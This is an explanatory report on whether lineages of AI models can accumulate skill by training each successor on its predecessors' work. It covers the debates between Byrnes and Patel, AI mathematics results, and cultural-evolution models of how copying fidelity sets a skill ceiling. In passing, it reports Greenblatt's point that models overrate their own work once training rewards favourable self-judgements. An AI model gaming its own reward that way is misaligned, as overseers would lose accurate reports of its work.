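# Can short-lived or unreliable learners accumulate skill across generations? Persistence and direct knowledge transfer in AI progress

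## What is the question, and what counts as a generation?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, do nearly all of their learning before anyone uses them. Once a developer releases a model, it does not change, and after some months the developer replaces it with a newer one. An electrician or a surgeon, by contrast, keeps learning on the job for decades. AI researchers use the term continual learning for learning that continues after deployment and builds on earlier learning. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called it a "huge huge problem". Others think a line of models could do without continual learning if each model passes on what it learned to the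 next, roughly as human generations do.

An exchange from 2026 shows this second view in its simplest form. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, had argued in an interview that humans invented language, science and a world economy with no outside help, and that a sealed-off population of language models couldn't do anything similar. One reader replied that this conflated individual learning with collective progress. The reader accepted that a person learns across a lifetime in a way that a language model can't, and that this matters a great deal to each person, but argued that it has nothing to do with humanity's progress over millennia. In the reader's view, that progress comes from each generation learning what it can and then training the next one to start from a better position, which language models can also do.

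The reader imagined a million copies of a future model, "Opus 9" (Opus is one of the model lines of the AI company Anthropic), working at the same time. Each copy would gather a week of experience, which would go into the training data for Opus 10 a month later. If the models in such a line cooperate about as closely as ants in a colony, is the lack of lifelong learning really a bottleneck?

A million weeks add up to about 19,000 years, but they run in parallel, so no instance gets past its first week. Unless the instances share notes, none can build on what another learns during that week. Each round therefore gives the line of models a very broad range of experience, but only a week's depth. Any further depth has to come from successive models, each starting where the last left off.

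Byrnes first answered that the story doesn't need an Opus 10. Opus 9 could just as well select data for its own further training, which would make this a story about getting continual learning to work in language models. He thought the two versions were equivalent, and he expected both to fail because the model would lock in its own mistakes. Whether they are equivalent depends on what training and replacement involve.

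### How developers train, freeze and replace a model

A neural network consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word-piece across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Fine-tuning trains these weights further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers also use people's ratings of the model's answers to adjust the weights so that the model behaves acceptably.

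Then they freeze it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, and Transformer points out that this is a good thing given current methods. If every conversation altered the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget much of its original training. A network doesn't store each thing it learns in a separate place, so training on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large ones.

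A frozen model can still take in text. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold around 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. The window's contents are lost when the session ends unless a program saves them. Chatbots that seem to remember their users have such a program, which stores facts in a database and puts them back into the window later. This changes only the stored text, not the model's weights.

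A developer has to train again to get new learning into the weights. The Transformer article describes this as retraining the model on everything it already learned plus the new material, and compares it to relearning how to drive from day one to learn parallel parking. A reader objected that this exaggerates, because a developer can continue pretraining from the existing weights and mix in some older data to limit the forgetting. The objection seems right, and the article lists blending old data with new among the workarounds that companies use. So a developer can make the next model either by starting over from random weights or by continuing from the old ones.

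### Persistence and succession

Suppose Anthropic trained the weights of Opus 9 further on a million weeks of selected experience and released the result. One could call it Opus 10 or an Opus 9 that has learned something, but the weights are the same under either name. Byrnes's equivalence is plainly true in this case, which is awkward for both camps. Someone who relies on successors still faces the problem of continual learning, because renaming the model doesn't fix defects in the cycle of gathering, selecting and training. And someone who insists on lifelong learning has to concede that if the cycle works, it hardly matters that no single model ever learned on the job.

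Byrnes took the same view in the comments on his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A commenter had suggested letting a model learn something from the text in its context window, generating training data from that, and training "either a new or a modified model" on the data. Byrnes treated this as a sketch of a continual-learning system, which might or might not be possible. If it worked, he added, the learning would come from the program that assembles data and runs the training in a loop. On that view, the learner is the whole loop, including the model.

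The equivalence is weaker when the developer starts over. A model trained from random weights, perhaps larger than the old one and of a different design, inherits from it only through the training data. A model that continues from the old weights starts with all of the old model's skills and bad habits, but risks losing some of them to catastrophic forgetting. This difference probably doesn't affect whether selected experience can teach a model anything new, but it could greatly affect how much of the old skill the new model keeps.

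The line between persistence and succession is partly a convention. Persistence means that one individual keeps learning over a long period and retains what it learned. Succession means that a new learner, the successor, replaces an old one, the predecessor, and takes over some of its knowledge or skill. A generation is the span from the start of one learner to its replacement. In AI, a generation is usually one trained version. It ends when a developer replaces the old weights with a new frozen set, even if the new weights began as a copy of the old. A model whose weights shifted a little with each day's work, with no new release, would count as persisting. Nightly fine-tuning falls in between and could be called either persistence or succession.

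Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects that within a decade or two, billions of human-like intelligences will be able to "copy and merge all their learnings". If a million instances pool what they learned into one set of weights, and that set then runs as a million instances, it's hard to say whether any of the originals survived. People forecasting AI progress may not need to settle that question.

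### Session, version and lineage

Arguments about whether AI "remembers" often go wrong over which thing is meant to do the remembering. There are at least three candidates, with very different lifespans:

- A session runs from the start of a conversation or task to its end, usually minutes or hours. New learning sits in the context window and the weights don't change. Sessions are getting more substantial: Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the length of task that models can reliably complete on their own at a doubling every four months or so, which is about eightfold a year. A longer session still ends, however.
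- A version lasts from one release to the next, typically some months. Every session of that version runs on the same frozen weights, so the millionth user gets a model no more experienced than the first user did. Unlike a person, a version finishes its education before it starts work.
- A lineage is the whole series of versions, such as all the Claude models. It can last for years, and its weights change with each replacement.

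"AI forgets everything" and "AI keeps getting better" can both hold at once, because the first is roughly true of sessions and the second is true of lineages. People sometimes offer one as a rebuttal of the other, which is an easy mistake to make when one name covers the session, the version and the lineage. When Anthropic suggests that "future versions of Claude could be continuously improved by Claude itself", the improvement belongs to the lineage, but whichever version was running at the time would do the work.

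Researchers who study how an AI system might refer to itself have arrived at much the same list. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a study of whether changing what a model says about itself also changes its behaviour, uses five conceptions of what the model's "I" refers to, including the instance, the weights and the family. A model with the family conception counts all the "checkpoints, finetunes and successors" of its series as itself, and ends only when none are left. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on recognising an AI character, cites six framings, including weights, instance and lineage. Another treats the self as the model together with the system around it. That would presumably make an agent's saved notes part of the agent, so an agent with good notes would persist to some degree even if its weights never changed. The paper also discusses a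 view on which a change of model breaks the instance even when the user's conversation continues, so what looks like one session from outside can span two versions.

Lineages of AI models have improved enormously, but that isn't yet evidence for the reader's scheme. Between GPT-2 and GPT-5, two models in OpenAI's series, people gathered more data, built larger networks and invented better training methods. The trend alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the experience of earlier models.

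### Failing at tasks and copying badly

"Unreliable" covers two largely unrelated faults. A model can fail at its tasks, or it can do them well but pass very little on to the next generation.

Failure at tasks does less damage when something can tell the failures from the successes. If each of the million instances attempts the same hard problem and one in a hundred solves it, they produce 10,000 solutions. A verifier is any test that separates good outputs from bad ones before a successor learns from them, such as a set of checks that a computer program has to pass. With a good verifier, the successor can train on the 10,000 solutions alone, and it may well become more reliable on that kind of problem than the instances that produced them. Without a verifier, the 990,000 failures go into the training data as well.

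Losses from bad copying compound across generations. The fidelity of a handover is the share of a predecessor's skill that its successor acquires. If fidelity is 80% and no generation adds anything of its own, five handovers leave 0.8⁵ of the original skill, or about a third. To keep skill from declining, each generation would have to make up the lost 20% through its own learning.

Unlike a human teacher, a computer can pass on skills perfectly by copying a file of weights, so a million instances can begin the week with identical skills. But copying only produces more instances of the same version. Moving a skill into different weights takes training, and the result depends heavily on what the training data look like. One comment in the exchange with Byrnes compared training on raw working notes to giving a middle schooler the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. Human students get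 papers, reviews, textbooks and problem sets, which take a lot of work to produce from notebooks.

### Information and skill

Each generation also has to pass on both information and skill. A new accountant at a firm needs to know which client always files late and where last year's records are. The accountant also needs skills, such as spotting a kind of error that nobody at the firm has seen before. The information can go into a handover note, but people who have tried to learn a trade from a manual tend to report that skill mostly can't be written down.

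Byrnes draws a similar distinction in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, where he uses "knowledge" for roughly what this report calls skill. For him, real continual learning can install new ways of understanding and acting in the world, as well as keep track of what's going on in it. A commenter asked whether an agent is continually learning if it records the user's favourite colour in a database and can look it up forever after. Byrnes replied that this definitely wasn't the real kind. The commenter then called his line arbitrary, because the same database could come to hold the usable contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. The challenge is fair. A note about a colour is clearly information, but a good written procedure may let its reader do something new, depending as much on the reader as on the text.

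The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a scheme close to the reader's, in which Anthropic collects records of its coding agent's successful work and trains a new model on them every month. The post argues that this might produce very powerful coding agents, but would only improve the model's general understanding of the world (its "world model"). It wouldn't supply the "world state", meaning where things currently stand in a particular job, which exists only in the working memory the model builds from its context window. If so, retraining a successor is not fully equivalent to keeping an experienced individual, because the successor could be a better accountant in general and still not know which client files late.

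The two criticisms are aimed at different tools. Byrnes doubts that notes can carry skill, and the blog post doubts that retraining can carry the details of a job. A lineage that used retraining for skill and notes for information would meet both complaints, if each channel worked well enough for its own purpose. The information side looks like the easier half, since a database already does some of it. Skill is what the dispute about long-run progress turns on, and the question can be put like this:

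*Can a lineage of AI models, none of which keeps learning for long, go on gaining skill from its own experience by training each successor on what its predecessors did, even though the predecessors often fail and the successors copy them imperfectly?*

The words "from its own experience" exclude gains that come from people supplying new data or better methods. The question says "go on gaining" because one successful handover would prove little. A successor can easily beat its predecessor once by training on the predecessor's best work, but the next successor may then fail to improve further.

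## Why might progress need individuals that persist?

The best-known argument for persistence comes from Patel (2025), who had spent, by his own estimate, over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. The tools cleaned up transcripts, found clips worth posting and helped write essays. These are short, self-contained, text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model very well. Patel rated the results five out of ten, but he was more bothered that they didn't improve. A human editor who started at five would notice what the audience responded to, work out why a clip had flopped, and be much better within months. However often Patel rewrote the model's instructions, he got no comparable improvement.

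Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they can "build up context, interrogate their own failures" and pick up small improvements as they practise, rather than because of their raw intelligence. Models do a little of this within a session. When Patel co-wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. After seeing his versions, the model started making good suggestions, but it lost that improvement when the session ended.

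Patel illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thinks nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, and that users currently have no other way to teach a model.

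### One lab's slides

Patel returned to the argument with a better example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of white blood cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought they were both right, and that the researcher had missed the point. A company could train a model to recognise macrophages in slides prepared by this lab, but it would have to train again for the lab's next small task, and again for the next lab.

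The difficulty is the fixed amount of work needed to automate each task. Suppose that collecting labelled slides, training a classifier and checking it takes a specialist two weeks, and the biologist spends two weeks a year on the task. The classifier then needs a year to save as much time as it took to build, if the lab doesn't change its methods in the meantime. A job contains perhaps a hundred tasks of that size, and they change from day to day. The biologist learns them while doing them, with a few words of correction from a colleague.

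Patel thinks people underrate how much of most jobs consists of skills specific to one company or situation, which no developer can put into a general model in advance. He accepts that for common tools such as web browsers, it's more efficient to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy learn it separately. He also takes AI companies' spending as evidence that models aren't about to learn on the job as people do. The companies pay a whole supply chain of firms for practice environments in which models learn to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Most of that spending would be pointless, he argues, if models could soon learn on the job.

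Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success), holds a more general version of this view with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis" as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need continuous updating. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. He disagrees more about how long the bottleneck will last than about whether it exists.

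The comparison leaves out most of the time and money it takes to train a human. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out that in many jobs a new employee doesn't make a profit for years, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Companies have rarely put anything like that effort into fitting a model to one role. This is a fair correction, though I expect Patel would answer that medical school also teaches doctors to adapt to the next lab's slides in an afternoon. Mowshowitz's reply to the saxophone example is harder to answer, because a teacher of language models can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as she likes, with notes of a million words or more and any software tools that would help.

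### Is learning really the bottleneck?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this in a reply to Patel's post, including that learning on the job is very useful. But he doubted that the lack of it was what held models back in most work. In mid-2025, models programming without supervision couldn't match a human who had three hours, which he attributed to their being bad at acting as agents, or just confused. These failures occur within three hours, well before six months of experience could help.

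Greenblatt also thought Patel had drawn too sharp a line between human learning and reinforcement learning. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or from the result itself, and their brains then make something like a reinforcement-learning update. A model could learn from the same two kinds of feedback, but current models would do worse because their judgements of their own work hold up poorly once training rewards favourable ones, and because they learn less from each example. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking.

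For Patel's own podcast tasks, he guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough, and that a model could probably run the training loop itself. Nobody had yet packaged this as an easy-to-use feature. If he's right, the calculation for the macrophage slides changes, because the main expense was two weeks of a specialist's time. A pipeline that an AI agent can build overnight is worth building for much smaller tasks. Patel had considered a model that invents its own practice problems from a user's feedback, but thought it sounded "really hard".

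Greenblatt expected AI companies to make up for poor learning efficiency with brute force, and to fully automate AI research before any model learned as efficiently as the best humans. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as efficiently as a person at that scale would be vastly superhuman almost immediately.

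Models have since completed much longer tasks with their weights still frozen during use, which fits Greenblatt's view that the limit in 2025 was something else. But this doesn't show that learning on the job was unimportant. One reader of his reply observed that some long tasks are a list of steps in which each step needs only the output of the one before, so a model gets better at them just by making fewer mistakes. Others, like Patel's editing job, require the worker to remember and learn from everything so far. As models overcome the other limits, such jobs should make up more of the work they still can't do.

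### Copying a learner

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a frozen language model can't reproduce what a long-running learner does, however well it has learned to imitate people. His argument doesn't depend on costs.

Byrnes starts from what he considers real learning algorithms, such as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a program chooses its next action and also has a rule for permanently changing its weights to improve later actions. It can start from random weights and reach expert level with nobody to copy, and each thing it learns can build on what it learned before. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same class.

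Now suppose that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout. The player starts out hopeless and improves over a million rounds of practice. The transformer trains on predicting each next move, much as a language model trains on predicting the next word. Then someone freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play by making whatever move it predicts. Byrnes expects it to do well at copying the play it has seen. But would it go on improving over the next ten million moves, until it was playing far better than its teacher ever had? He thinks not, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

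1. The player improved because its weights changed millions of times, with each change building on the last.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change. All it has to work with are its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input.
3. To keep improving as the player would, it would therefore have to simulate an entire different network, along with millions of updates to that network, inside its own activations.
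4. An imaginary computer with unlimited power could do this, because it could search through every possible program until it found the player's own learning algorithm. Training a transformer searches only the things a transformer can compute, and settles on whichever comes closest.
5. So the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, with real changes to real weights. A developer who does that has stopped imitating a learner and built one.

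By the same argument, a language model may be good at imitating Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, without being able to imitate how he learned during that month. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few learning steps from the text in its context window. He thinks future models might also reproduce what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute, because people can't build new concepts in a minute either.

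The argument depends mostly on the third step, which several commenters questioned. One asked why simulating the learning process should be impossible given a large enough context window. Another cited experiments in which a transformer, trained on the learning histories of other programs, seemed to have picked up a way of learning. Byrnes asked whether the transformer had ever beaten the best play in its training data. A person who watches a friend take an hour to beat a boss in a video game, and then beats it in five minutes, has learned how to beat that boss, not how to learn. The commenter looked at the graph again and conceded that it couldn't settle the matter. Byrnes proposed cutting off the training data well before the original programs stop improving and checking whether the transformer continues to improve, which seems a good test.

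Another commenter thought the argument was sound but misnamed, because the problem comes from the transformer's design and would remain under any training method. This matters for current models, which are trained with a lot of reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Byrnes admitted he had been a bit sloppy in moving between the two.

### Sealed rooms and missing textbooks

Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes asks what would happen if someone sealed such a datacentre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world for its inhabitants to live in. He expects that human geniuses would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but that language models with frozen weights would not.

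His reason is clearest in a second thought experiment, in which a language model is trained on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or take the subject further. Concepts such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors refer to one another, so almost any sentence in the textbooks would link one meaningless word to another. A human student would also be lost at first, but over some weeks her brain would change and the sentences would begin to make sense. The notes she had made by then wouldn't have helped her much on the first day.

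One commenter thought a big enough database should count as continual learning. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who is given useful knowledge from 1,000 textbooks and told to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a laser safety rule but doesn't know what a laser, a nanosecond or a beam diameter is. The commenter objected that language models, unlike Grog, already understand a great deal. Byrnes answered that nobody in 2026 understands the sciences of 2100, and a model facing those would be in Grog's position.

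Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The Grog example shows only that a database is useless to a reader who understands none of it, which the commenter could accept. Most new work starts much closer to what the people doing it already know. The disagreement depends on how far a frozen model can get beyond its training, and Byrnes has a more technical argument about that.

### Can a model explain things to itself?

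A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. Each layer can use values computed for earlier tokens, but only from lower layers, so layer 4 can't use anything that layer 7 computed. This means that the number of steps that can build on one another within a pass can't exceed the number of layers, no matter how much text is in the window. Byrnes argues that some ideas have to be understood before others. A model can't understand eigenvectors before it understands matrix multiplication, and if neither is in the weights, it has to work out both from scratch every time it produces a token.

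One objection is that models aren't limited to a single pass, because they can reason at length in writing before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Each token a model produces is fed back in as input, so a conclusion formed in the top layer can reach the lowest layer through the text. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, information can pass through up to a million layers in sequence. One commenter argued that a model could use this to teach itself. After working out what a matrix is, it could write a clear explanation, which its early layers could turn into a usable internal representation on later passes. The stored values would then do much the same job as updated weights. Reinforcement learning might also train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when the first didn't help.

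Byrnes wasn't persuaded. He answered that the model's reasoning is just more text in the window, so it can be treated as extra pages of the textbook. The textbook presumably already explained clearly what a matrix is. On each pass the model processes the whole extended textbook "with fresh eyes", and must understand enough of it in that one pass to produce a useful token.

By the end, the two had narrowed their disagreement. Byrnes's argument requires that no text of any length can take a model from knowing no linear algebra to a working grasp of eigenvectors within one pass. The commenter agreed that this, if true, would rule out learning the subject from context. His own argument requires that such a text exist for some model in the near future, and that training can produce a model that writes it. He thought both were plausible, but he admitted that current models are bad at this and became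 a bit less confident during the exchange.

There may be a middle way. In long division, each written line makes the next one easy, so a person can get the right answer without holding the whole calculation in mind or knowing much about why the method works. A model might likewise take a long series of small, correct steps with an unfamiliar concept without ever grasping the whole of it in one pass. Byrnes grants that a model could follow a procedure blindly in this way, but thinks it isn't a realistic route to new science. That view was reasonable in March 2026, and it can now be checked against a lot of mathematics.

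### New theorems and new concepts

Part of Byrnes's evidence was that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, weren't coming up with useful new conceptual frames. Two months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this one of the central open problems of discrete geometry.

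In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture holds that if a map built from polynomials is reversible close to every point, it's reversible as a whole. Fable's counterexample is a map in three variables that meets this condition but sends three different points to the same place. It takes only a few lines to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calculated that 1,299 coefficients all have to cancel for the example to work, while a general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

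Tao also explains in his post why the example works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it back into a linear and a quadratic part, which correspond to the three points. The rest of the construction makes the map locally reversible and fits it into three dimensions. Tao had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why one of the choices makes it fit. The ingredients are old and the geometric account came after the example, so as far as this shows, Fable had found an extraordinary object but not a new concept.

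The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November are similar in this respect. Computing a matrix's determinant takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and since the late 1970s mathematicians had conjectured that a similar quantity, the permanent, needs far more. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) described both as a difficult "compression" step followed by diagonalization, a classic method of building something that differs from every item on a list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme developed to attack a closely related question. So the models solved the problem without the new theory that human experts had thought it might need. That is impressive, but it is close to the opposite of inventing a new theory.

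Also in November, Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years. Until then it's hard to say whether the proof contains new concepts.

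The best evidence against Byrnes comes from October, when OpenAI released 372 results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the long code and short code that specialists already knew. She also found the paper close to unreadable without AI help. Assuming that the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked, it must have defined something absent from its training and then reasoned about it correctly at length. The linear algebra thought experiment was supposed to rule this out, although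 inventing a new code from familiar kinds of parts is a much smaller step than inventing a whole missing field.

Solving a problem is still different from creating a concept that later work builds on. People value the matrix because thousands of later results use it, whatever problem it first helped with. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen asked what wider theory would have made the approach of another AI proof obvious, and what else its techniques could prove. He had no idea, and an hour of questioning ChatGPT left him frustrated. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, argues that solving problems was always a stand-in for more valuable long-term goals, and worked well as one only while proofs were scarce.

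The lack of new concepts so far doesn't prove that models can't produce them. New ideas usually take years to prove valuable, and these are months old. Confident statements about models' limits have also become outdated. In August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) argued that models couldn't yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a much bigger flood of results. Gowers warned that this might soon be out of date, and the 372 results came eight weeks later. There are also signs that people are taking up models' ideas. Aaronson reports that a model supplied all the main ideas for a faster algorithm for a classic network problem, which Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues checked, simplified and published.

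Byrnes could also reply as he did when a commenter brought up a system that learned to prove theorems. He pointed out that the system relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for millennia without proof assistants. Tao likewise attributes AI's success in mathematics partly to proofs being objectively checkable. So the year's results show that frozen models can do highly original work where a reliable verifier exists. They are much weaker evidence about fields without one, and nobody has yet shown a series of models building new concepts on earlier ones, as human mathematicians have.

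### What a successor could inherit

Patel's saxophone story counts against succession only where predecessors pass on nothing but text. Each student in the story starts with untrained lips and fingers, but a successor that trains on its predecessors' work gets changed weights, which is closer to being born with the last student's technique. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post about giving agents better notes and documentation, also expects the real gains in intelligence to come from the next generation of models.

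The macrophage example is more of a problem for succession, because the way one lab prepares its slides is local knowledge, like the accountant's late-filing client. Even if the lab's records went into the training data, they would arrive months late, and the lab might have changed its methods by then. Succession could meet this objection only with very frequent, local updates, which would make it hard to distinguish from persistence. Patel finds a mixture of the two plausible. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents might learn in separate jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. He expects diminishing returns, since the millionth consultant is unlikely to see much that the others missed.

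Byrnes's imitation argument, by contrast, applies only to frozen weights, and every successor gets new weights. If a model without linear algebra fails to understand the textbooks in its context window, a developer can train the next model on them. The limit on serial steps then restricts how far each generation can go beyond its predecessor, but not how far the lineage can go in total. Suppose a frozen model can get just one concept beyond its training and write it up well enough to teach. If training puts that concept into its successor's weights, the successor can start from there, and 50 generations could add 50 concepts, each building on the last. Byrnes's concession that a model can imitate a few steps of learning is compatible with this.

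The sealed datacentre would still be a problem if the first step were impossible, because there would be nothing new to write up. The Unique Games proof suggests that the first step is possible at least sometimes. Byrnes also believes that no closed system of language models can invent useful concepts and get them into its own weights, which would rule out the tower. His main reason is that the models would train on their own mistakes. He doesn't rely on the argument about imitation, which doesn't support this belief.

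## Can learners with short lives accumulate skill at all?

In the example of 50 generations that each add one concept, every successor learned everything its predecessors knew, instantly and without loss. Real successors need time to catch up, and they miss some of what there was to learn. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how skills and beliefs change as people pass them on, have been modelling both problems for decades, mostly with Stone Age toolmakers in mind. They want to explain cumulative culture, which is knowledge that improves over generations beyond what one individual could work out alone.

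Four quantities recur in this work: how long a learner lives, how much existing skill it acquires, how long that takes, and how fast it discovers anything new. A simple illustrative model made up for this report uses only these four and gives a good part of the answer.

### Why imperfect copying leads to a ceiling

Suppose each learner lives for T years and its predecessor left a stock of skill S. The learner first acquires a share φ of that stock, where φ is the fidelity of the handover, and each unit it acquires takes c years. It spends the rest of its life discovering new skill at a rate of d units a year. It then ends its life with

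S′ = φS + d(T − cφS)

The first term is what it inherited, and the second is what it discovered in the time it had left. As the stock grows, each generation loses more in the handover and spends longer catching up, so growth slows. It stops when a generation discovers only just enough to replace what went missing. Setting S′ equal to S gives the ceiling:

S* = dT / (1 − φ + dcφ)

Suppose a learner lives 20 years (T = 20) and discovers one unit of skill a year (d = 1), so a learner with nobody to copy ends up with 20 units. If copying is ten times as fast as discovery (c = 0.1) and half the skill gets through, the ceiling is about 36 units, less than two lifetimes' worth. If 90% gets through, it's about 105. If copying is a hundred times as fast as discovery and 99% gets through, the ceiling is about 1,005 units, or 50 lifetimes' worth.

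| Fidelity (φ) | Cost per unit (c) | Stock after 10 generations | After 100 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 92 | 105 | 105 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 130 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 183 | 870 | 1,005 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | none |

If copying is perfect and instant, the equation becomes S′ = S + dT and the ceiling disappears. Ten such learners in a row accumulate as much skill as one learner would in 200 years. If copying is perfect but takes time, the ceiling remains. In the third row, nothing is lost, but once the stock reaches 200 units, a learner needs all 20 years of its life to acquire it and dies before discovering anything.

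The fourth row shows that short experiments can mislead. After ten generations, the line of learners has 183 units and the persistent learner has 200, which an observer might well call a tie, but after 100 generations the line has less than half as much as the persistent learner.

If nothing else changes, a shorter life lowers the ceiling in proportion. But if T falls from 20 to 10 while the effort of copying and the share lost at each handover also halve, the ceiling in the second row falls only from 105 to 103. The ceiling depends roughly on how much a line of learners loses per year, so frequent handovers are fine if each one is accurate enough and takes little enough effort.

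The comparison also slightly favors persistence, because the persistent learner is assumed never to forget. *Use it or lose it* simulated Neanderthals who depended on wildfires to light their campfires. Groups lost the practice more often than they kept it, and memory decay was a critical factor.

### When there is too much to learn

The third row of the table is close to a published result. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) simulated learners that each had a fixed amount of effort to use over their lives. They used it first to copy the previous generation and then, if any was left, to make discoveries. Skills had to be learned in a fixed order, as algebra comes before calculus. Each skill had 100 possible versions, about half of them useless and a few very good.

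In the main runs, each learner had 1,000 units of effort. Copying a step took 5 units, and each attempt at discovery took 10. Copying 200 steps would therefore use up all of a learner's effort, and skill levelled off in every simulated society.

Mesoudi also varied the number of learners, which bears on the idea of a million copies of one AI model. Up to a point, larger populations reached higher skill ceilings because they were more likely to find the few very good versions of each skill. When learners copied the best version of each skill, the benefit stopped growing at around 100 learners. That is roughly the number of versions available at each step, so by then somebody nearly always found the best one. Adding learners also didn't increase how much any single learner could take in, which is the real constraint.

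Learners who picked the best available version of each skill separately also accumulated more skill than those who copied everything from the most successful individual, because even that individual had some poor skills, which they copied along with the good ones. Easy discovery could make this worse, because an individual who discovered several things in one life might owe its success to two of them, and the next generation would copy the rest as well. For AI, this is an argument for using a verifier to check each piece of work rather than training on everything the best predecessor did.

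There is some evidence that this constraint is affecting humans. Mesoudi cites work by Benjamin Jones showing that the peak age for major discoveries and inventions rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, mostly because training took longer. But people also invent better ways of teaching and better tools for research. When Mesoudi made copying and discovery easier as knowledge accumulated, skill rose slowly, then took off, then levelled out much higher. The levelling out follows from an assumption that learning always takes at least some effort.

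His model has only one line of skills, and each learner has to acquire all of it. Human societies avoid this by specialising, so a doctor doesn't need to know how to build a bridge. Even if there is a ceiling on what each learner can acquire, a population of specialists can hold far more than any one member can learn. The limit is therefore most serious for subjects that are deep rather than broad, where each discovery depends on a long chain of earlier ones.

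### How accurate does copying have to be?

In the illustration, the maximum skill rises smoothly as fidelity improves. In other models, almost no skill accumulates until fidelity passes a threshold, and then a great deal does.

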